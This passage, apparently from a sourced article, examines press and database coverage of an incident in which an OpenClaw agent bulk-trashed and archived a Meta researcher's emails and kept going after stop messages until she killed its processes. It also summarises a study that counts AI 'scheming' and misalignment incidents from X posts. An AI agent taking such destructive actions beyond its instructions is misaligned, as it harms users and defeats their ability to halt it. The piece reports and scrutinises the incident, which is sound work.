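
Embarrassing OpenClaw this way would have been a strange plan, since much of the ridicule fell on Meta. Yue also blamed herself and did little to prolong the attention after answering questions on X. None of this proves that the screenshots are genuine, but the only grounds for suspicion are the timing and a possible motive.

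### Company bans before the post

Several companies had restricted OpenClaw weeks before Yue's post. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes at length from a Wired report on the restrictions. On 26 January, before any of his 20 employees had installed the program, Jason Grad, chief executive of the internet company Massive, told them to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts.

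An employee of the software company Valere posted about OpenClaw on an internal channel on 29 January, and the company's president quickly banned it. Guy Pistone, the chief executive, feared that it could reach clients' credit card details and code through a developer's computer. A week later he let a research team try it on an old machine. The team advised restricting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel, and warned that users must accept that "the bot can be tricked". Pistone gave a team 60 days to find out whether Valere could make OpenClaw safe.

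Wired's evidence about Meta is thinner than later summaries suggest. An unnamed executive there said he had warned his team that they could lose their jobs for running OpenClaw on their usual work computers, because he thought it unpredictable and a threat to privacy. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), dated 16 February, describes this as a ban by Meta, but one manager's order to one team doesn't establish a company-wide ban. The order also concerned work laptops, and nothing reported about Yue's private Mac mini suggests that she violated the order.

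### Restrictions in China and a new agent at Meta

Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported on 11 March that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. For some employees, the ban also covered personal phones on the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

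These details came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). Some of the official response was public, however. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published guidelines for OpenClaw, and that the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance.

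The reports attribute the restrictions to security risks and a surge in Chinese use of the program. Chinese media had covered Yue's case in February, so officials may have known about it, but no known report cites it as a reason.

Even after the earlier warning, Meta was reportedly encouraging employees by September to use its own OpenClaw-like system, according to Wired reporting cited in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026). This is compatible with the executive's order, since a company can set the permissions and keep the records of an agent it runs itself.

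## What has been checked about the emails and the sources

No reporter or researcher has reported seeing Yue's mailbox, OpenClaw's logs or the session file from the run. Outsiders can check the software, and it is consistent with her account. The search in her screenshot is a working gog command, and OpenClaw's code at the time would have treated all three of her orders to stop as ordinary chat. This supports her account only mildly, because the code would have treated almost any full sentence that way. These checks don't show how much mail the agent moved or where the mail went.

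### Requests for comment

TechCrunch asked Yue for comment and reported that she did not reply. No other outlet is known to have contacted her, and neither Meta nor OpenClaw's developers are known to have commented on the deletions. For her article of 23 February, Goldman spoke to several people who build or sell AI agents, but everything she quotes from Yue was already on X.

ClawdBytes (2026) reports that Yue shared her screenshots with The Times of India, but the newspaper more likely reprinted them than received them from her directly. The ClawdBytes page is dated 24 February, when the screenshots had been public on X since the previous day, and it says that the story came through a Google News feed. It also reports that OpenClaw had issued no formal statement, but doesn't mention anyone asking for one.

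The Daily Star, TechBriefly and Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, all state as fact that compaction removed Yue's instruction, though nobody has checked this. They cite OpenClaw's documentation and GitHub complaints from users who had lost days of context. That evidence shows that compaction can lose information, but not that it did so in Yue's case.

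### The number of emails

The figure of "hundreds" of emails comes from the agent's apology, which The Daily Star quotes most fully. This rough figure covers trashed and archived mail together. The agent may have been counting conversations rather than messages, since gog's search lists conversations, which can each contain several messages.

The figure is plausible. The search in the screenshot returned up to 20 conversations at a time, so ten rounds could have reached 200. But no one has compared the figure with the mailbox, and Yue's message to the agent was tentative: "It seems that you were deleting my emails". Windows Central and the OECD entry of 23 February also say "hundreds", but give no evidence beyond her thread.

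TechBriefly and Çıtak both used the figure "more than 200" on 24 February. Both attribute it to Yue's account on X, but the post that Çıtak embeds contains no number, and neither do Yue's other posts as quoted in the press. The two articles also share many other details in nearly the same order, including a claim that 18 percent of 1.5 million OpenClaw agents had misbehaved. They probably have a common source, or one drew on the other.

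The figure can't be traced any further. The most likely explanation is that someone took "hundreds" to mean at least two hundred, and later writers treated this as a count. Channel15's blog post *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026) included the figure by 25 February, and TMTPost published it a day later. Repetition by other outlets isn't further evidence that the figure is correct.

Çıtak also changes how the episode ended, making the agent look much easier to control than it was. He writes that the agent recognised its error after deleting more than 200 emails, wrote itself a new rule and "then proceeded to stop its destructive activity". According to Yue, the agent stopped because she killed its processes, and it apologised only when she questioned it afterwards.

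The earliest known report that Yue lost her "entire inbox" is Goldman's, published at 2:33 PM Eastern Time on 23 February, about 16 hours after Yue's post. Yue had written of watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox", which describes what it was doing before she stopped it. Goldman may have taken this to mean that the agent had deleted everything. LatestLY used "entire inbox" in its headline and "hundreds" in its text. Both could be true of a small inbox, but Yue had called hers "too huge".

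The screenshot is the best evidence against the claim that the agent deleted the "entire" inbox. Even if the agent had completed its plan, mail from 15 February onwards and everything on its keep list would have stayed in the inbox. For the same reason, ForkLog is wrong to say the agent was deleting everything "indiscriminately".

IBTimes UK gives the largest number, "thousands of messages", and no earlier source for it is known. The same article says the incident "nearly" erased all her correspondence, so it doesn't claim that the inbox was emptied.

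The AI Incident Database makes the weakest claim, that the agent "tried" to delete Yue's emails. This fits the screenshot of the commands, which shows no result from Gmail, but it is probably too cautious for the case as a whole. In its apology, the agent described mail it had already moved, and Yue shared the apology without disputing it.

### What became of the mail

The comment in the screenshot mentions only trashing, and the apology mentions only trashing and archiving. If both are accurate, Yue could have recovered everything. Gmail keeps trashed emails for 30 days, so she had until about 24 March to recover anything the agent trashed on 22 February, and she knew about the problem that same evening.

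Yue is not known to have said whether she restored the mail or lost any of it permanently. Her silence slightly suggests that she recovered it. She would probably have mentioned losing years of correspondence, especially while answering questions about the incident, but she may not have thought a recovery was worth another post.

The archived messages would have been harder to pick out than the trashed ones. OpenClaw's session file could have helped her find them, because gog's batch command takes the ID of each message. But if the agent used a loop to fill in the IDs, the file might contain only the loop and not the IDs themselves.

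The outcome could have been worse if the agent had also emptied the trash or permanently deleted messages. The screenshot doesn't show a command for permanent deletion, and there is no sign that the agent used one. Nobody has reported whether Yue had granted the permission that permanent deletion requires.

Only ClawdBytes reports a total loss. It cites a follow-up note from Yue that "no archived or trashed copies remained". No other outlet quotes such a note, and the claim contradicts the agent's apology. ClawdBytes also reports that she asked the agent to sort and prioritise incoming mail, which doesn't match her own wording. Its claim of a total loss is most likely an error.

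Headlines that say "deleted" are accurate in Gmail's everyday sense of the word. The OECD entry of 23 February goes further, mentioning "data loss" and classifying the harm to Yue's property as "realized". She suffered a disruption, but nobody has established that she lost any data.

### Details that changed in retelling

Yue's posts, as quoted in the press, don't name the chat app. Landymore and AIChief's *Openclaw Alert*, a rewritten copy of a 23 February report in The Verge, both say she used WhatsApp. Channel15 says it was Telegram but gives no source. Krebs on Security mentions an "instant message" without naming the app. WhatsApp is much better supported, since two news outlets name it and only a blog names a different app.

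Other details have changed too:

| Detail | Best-supported version | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | WhatsApp | Telegram (Channel15) |
| Orders to stop | Three | Two (Tom's Hardware) |
| Mailbox | Probably a personal Gmail account | "Professional correspondence" (IBTimes UK) |
| Yue's job | Director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs | Director of "safety and alignment" (404 Media, Krebs on Security); "AI security researcher" (ForkLog); "Meta head" (Çıtak) |
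| End of the run | Yue killed the processes on the Mac mini | The agent stopped itself (Çıtak) |
| Before the apology | Yue restarted OpenClaw | Yue rebooted the computer (Channel15) |
| Date of Yue's post | 22 February in California, 23 February in UTC | 20 February (CoClaw); 24 February (ClawdBytes) |

Yue described killing processes, and her quoted posts don't mention pulling out a network cable. Cutting the connection would have kept further commands from reaching Gmail.

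Most of these errors barely affect the account of what happened. The choice between WhatsApp and Telegram, for example, doesn't explain the failure, because OpenClaw checked for stop phrases on the host. Channel15 also wrongly blames a Telegram interface that "failed to register" her commands. A reader who believed this might switch to another app and have the same problem.

The inflated job titles have had more effect, because much of the public argument was about Yue's position. Kate Crawford called Yue "head of AI safety", which suggests responsibility for safety across Meta, but Yue's actual title covers alignment in one part of the company.

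### Two database entries from the same thread

Software compiled the OECD entry on Yue's case from news reports, and the entry carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. Nothing in the entry suggests that anyone at the OECD contacted her or examined the mailbox.

Some of the monitor's categories are doubtful. It lists "Workers" and "Business" as the affected parties and gives the business function as the management and security of computer systems. These labels make the incident look like a failure at a company, although Yue was apparently using the agent on her own computer and mail. A researcher filtering the monitor's entries for workplace incidents could count her case by mistake.

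The AI Incident Database, by contrast, has human editors who group news reports under numbered incidents. Daniel Atherton edited the entry on Yue, number 1542. The one report behind the entry, which dates from 18 June, is a Business Insider article about her posts. The entry's title includes the word "reportedly", and its list of the people and systems involved is labelled "alleged".

The entry lists "OpenClaw users" and "Email account holders" among those harmed, along with Yue. Its only source is an article about her case, so these appear to be general categories rather than additional victims.

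Both databases work from press coverage of Yue's thread, so neither entry independently confirms the account. Confirmation would need evidence that doesn't depend on the thread, such as the session file or a statement from someone who had seen the mailbox. The entries agree that mail was the target and that Yue had to go to the Mac mini, but this is because they summarise the same account. They are still useful for finding the story and seeing how others classified it.

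### How the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted the case

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, did use Yue's post directly in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). The researchers searched X for signs of AI systems "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that the systems' users or developers don't share. They also counted behaviour that was covert or pursued such goals, but not both, such as an agent openly acting against its user's wishes.

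The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded most of them and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

Yue's case is one of the 698. It accounted for 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts, about one in eight, while the next most discussed incident had 11. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 112 posts concerned the same event, and their table of examples identifies the case by the ID number of Yue's original post. Without the merging, one evening's inbox deletions would have looked like many similar failures.

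Shaffer Shane and colleagues classify the case as "misalignment", which by their definition can be a single action against the user's intentions. They don't classify it as strategic misalignment, which requires several steps towards an unwanted objective, or as scheming, which also requires concealment. That is reasonable, because the agent was posting its commands to the chat where Yue could read them.

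Their description of the agent as "explicitly ignoring" Yue's orders to stop is less reliable than the classification, because OpenClaw had probably never passed those orders to the model. Claude Opus 4.6 judged one post at a time, with its images, so when it scored Yue's original post it could not see the separate reply in which she explained about compaction. A score of 5 or more was supposed to mean that ordinary malfunction was the less plausible explanation. In this case, a lost instruction and unrecognised stop messages are at least as plausible as an agent that understood her and carried on anyway. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary causes can look like misalignment, and they include failure to recall instructions among those causes.

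The study doesn't authenticate the screenshots either. Claude Opus 4.6 assessed whether each post was plausible and marked down likely jokes, scams and advertising, but the researchers acknowledge that some reports could still be fake or exaggerated. They suggest contacting the people who posted them as a possible further check. They consider links to shared chats more reliable than screenshots because users can't alter the shared chats, but Yue's evidence was screenshots.

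The centre has since continued the work through an observatory. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 "loss-of-control incidents" in 2026, still relying on what people post on X. The larger total doesn't mean that any individual report has been checked more thoroughly. The observatory says its figures are likely to be too low because many users never report what happened to them.

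Coverage of the study has also made Yue's case look like a new one. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* quotes "an unnamed chatbot" admitting that it had "bulk trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without showing the plan first. The quotation is, with small changes, the apology Yue posted in February. The article also refers to "chatbots" in the plural, as if several had made the same admission.

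The case then seems to have appeared again in the OECD's monitor. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry dated 27 March, summarises coverage of the study and lists "unauthorized deletion of emails and files" among its findings. At least some of those emails are very probably Yue's. If so, three entries in the database draw on her thread, including those of 23 and 28 February, and only the 23 February entry has her name in its summary.
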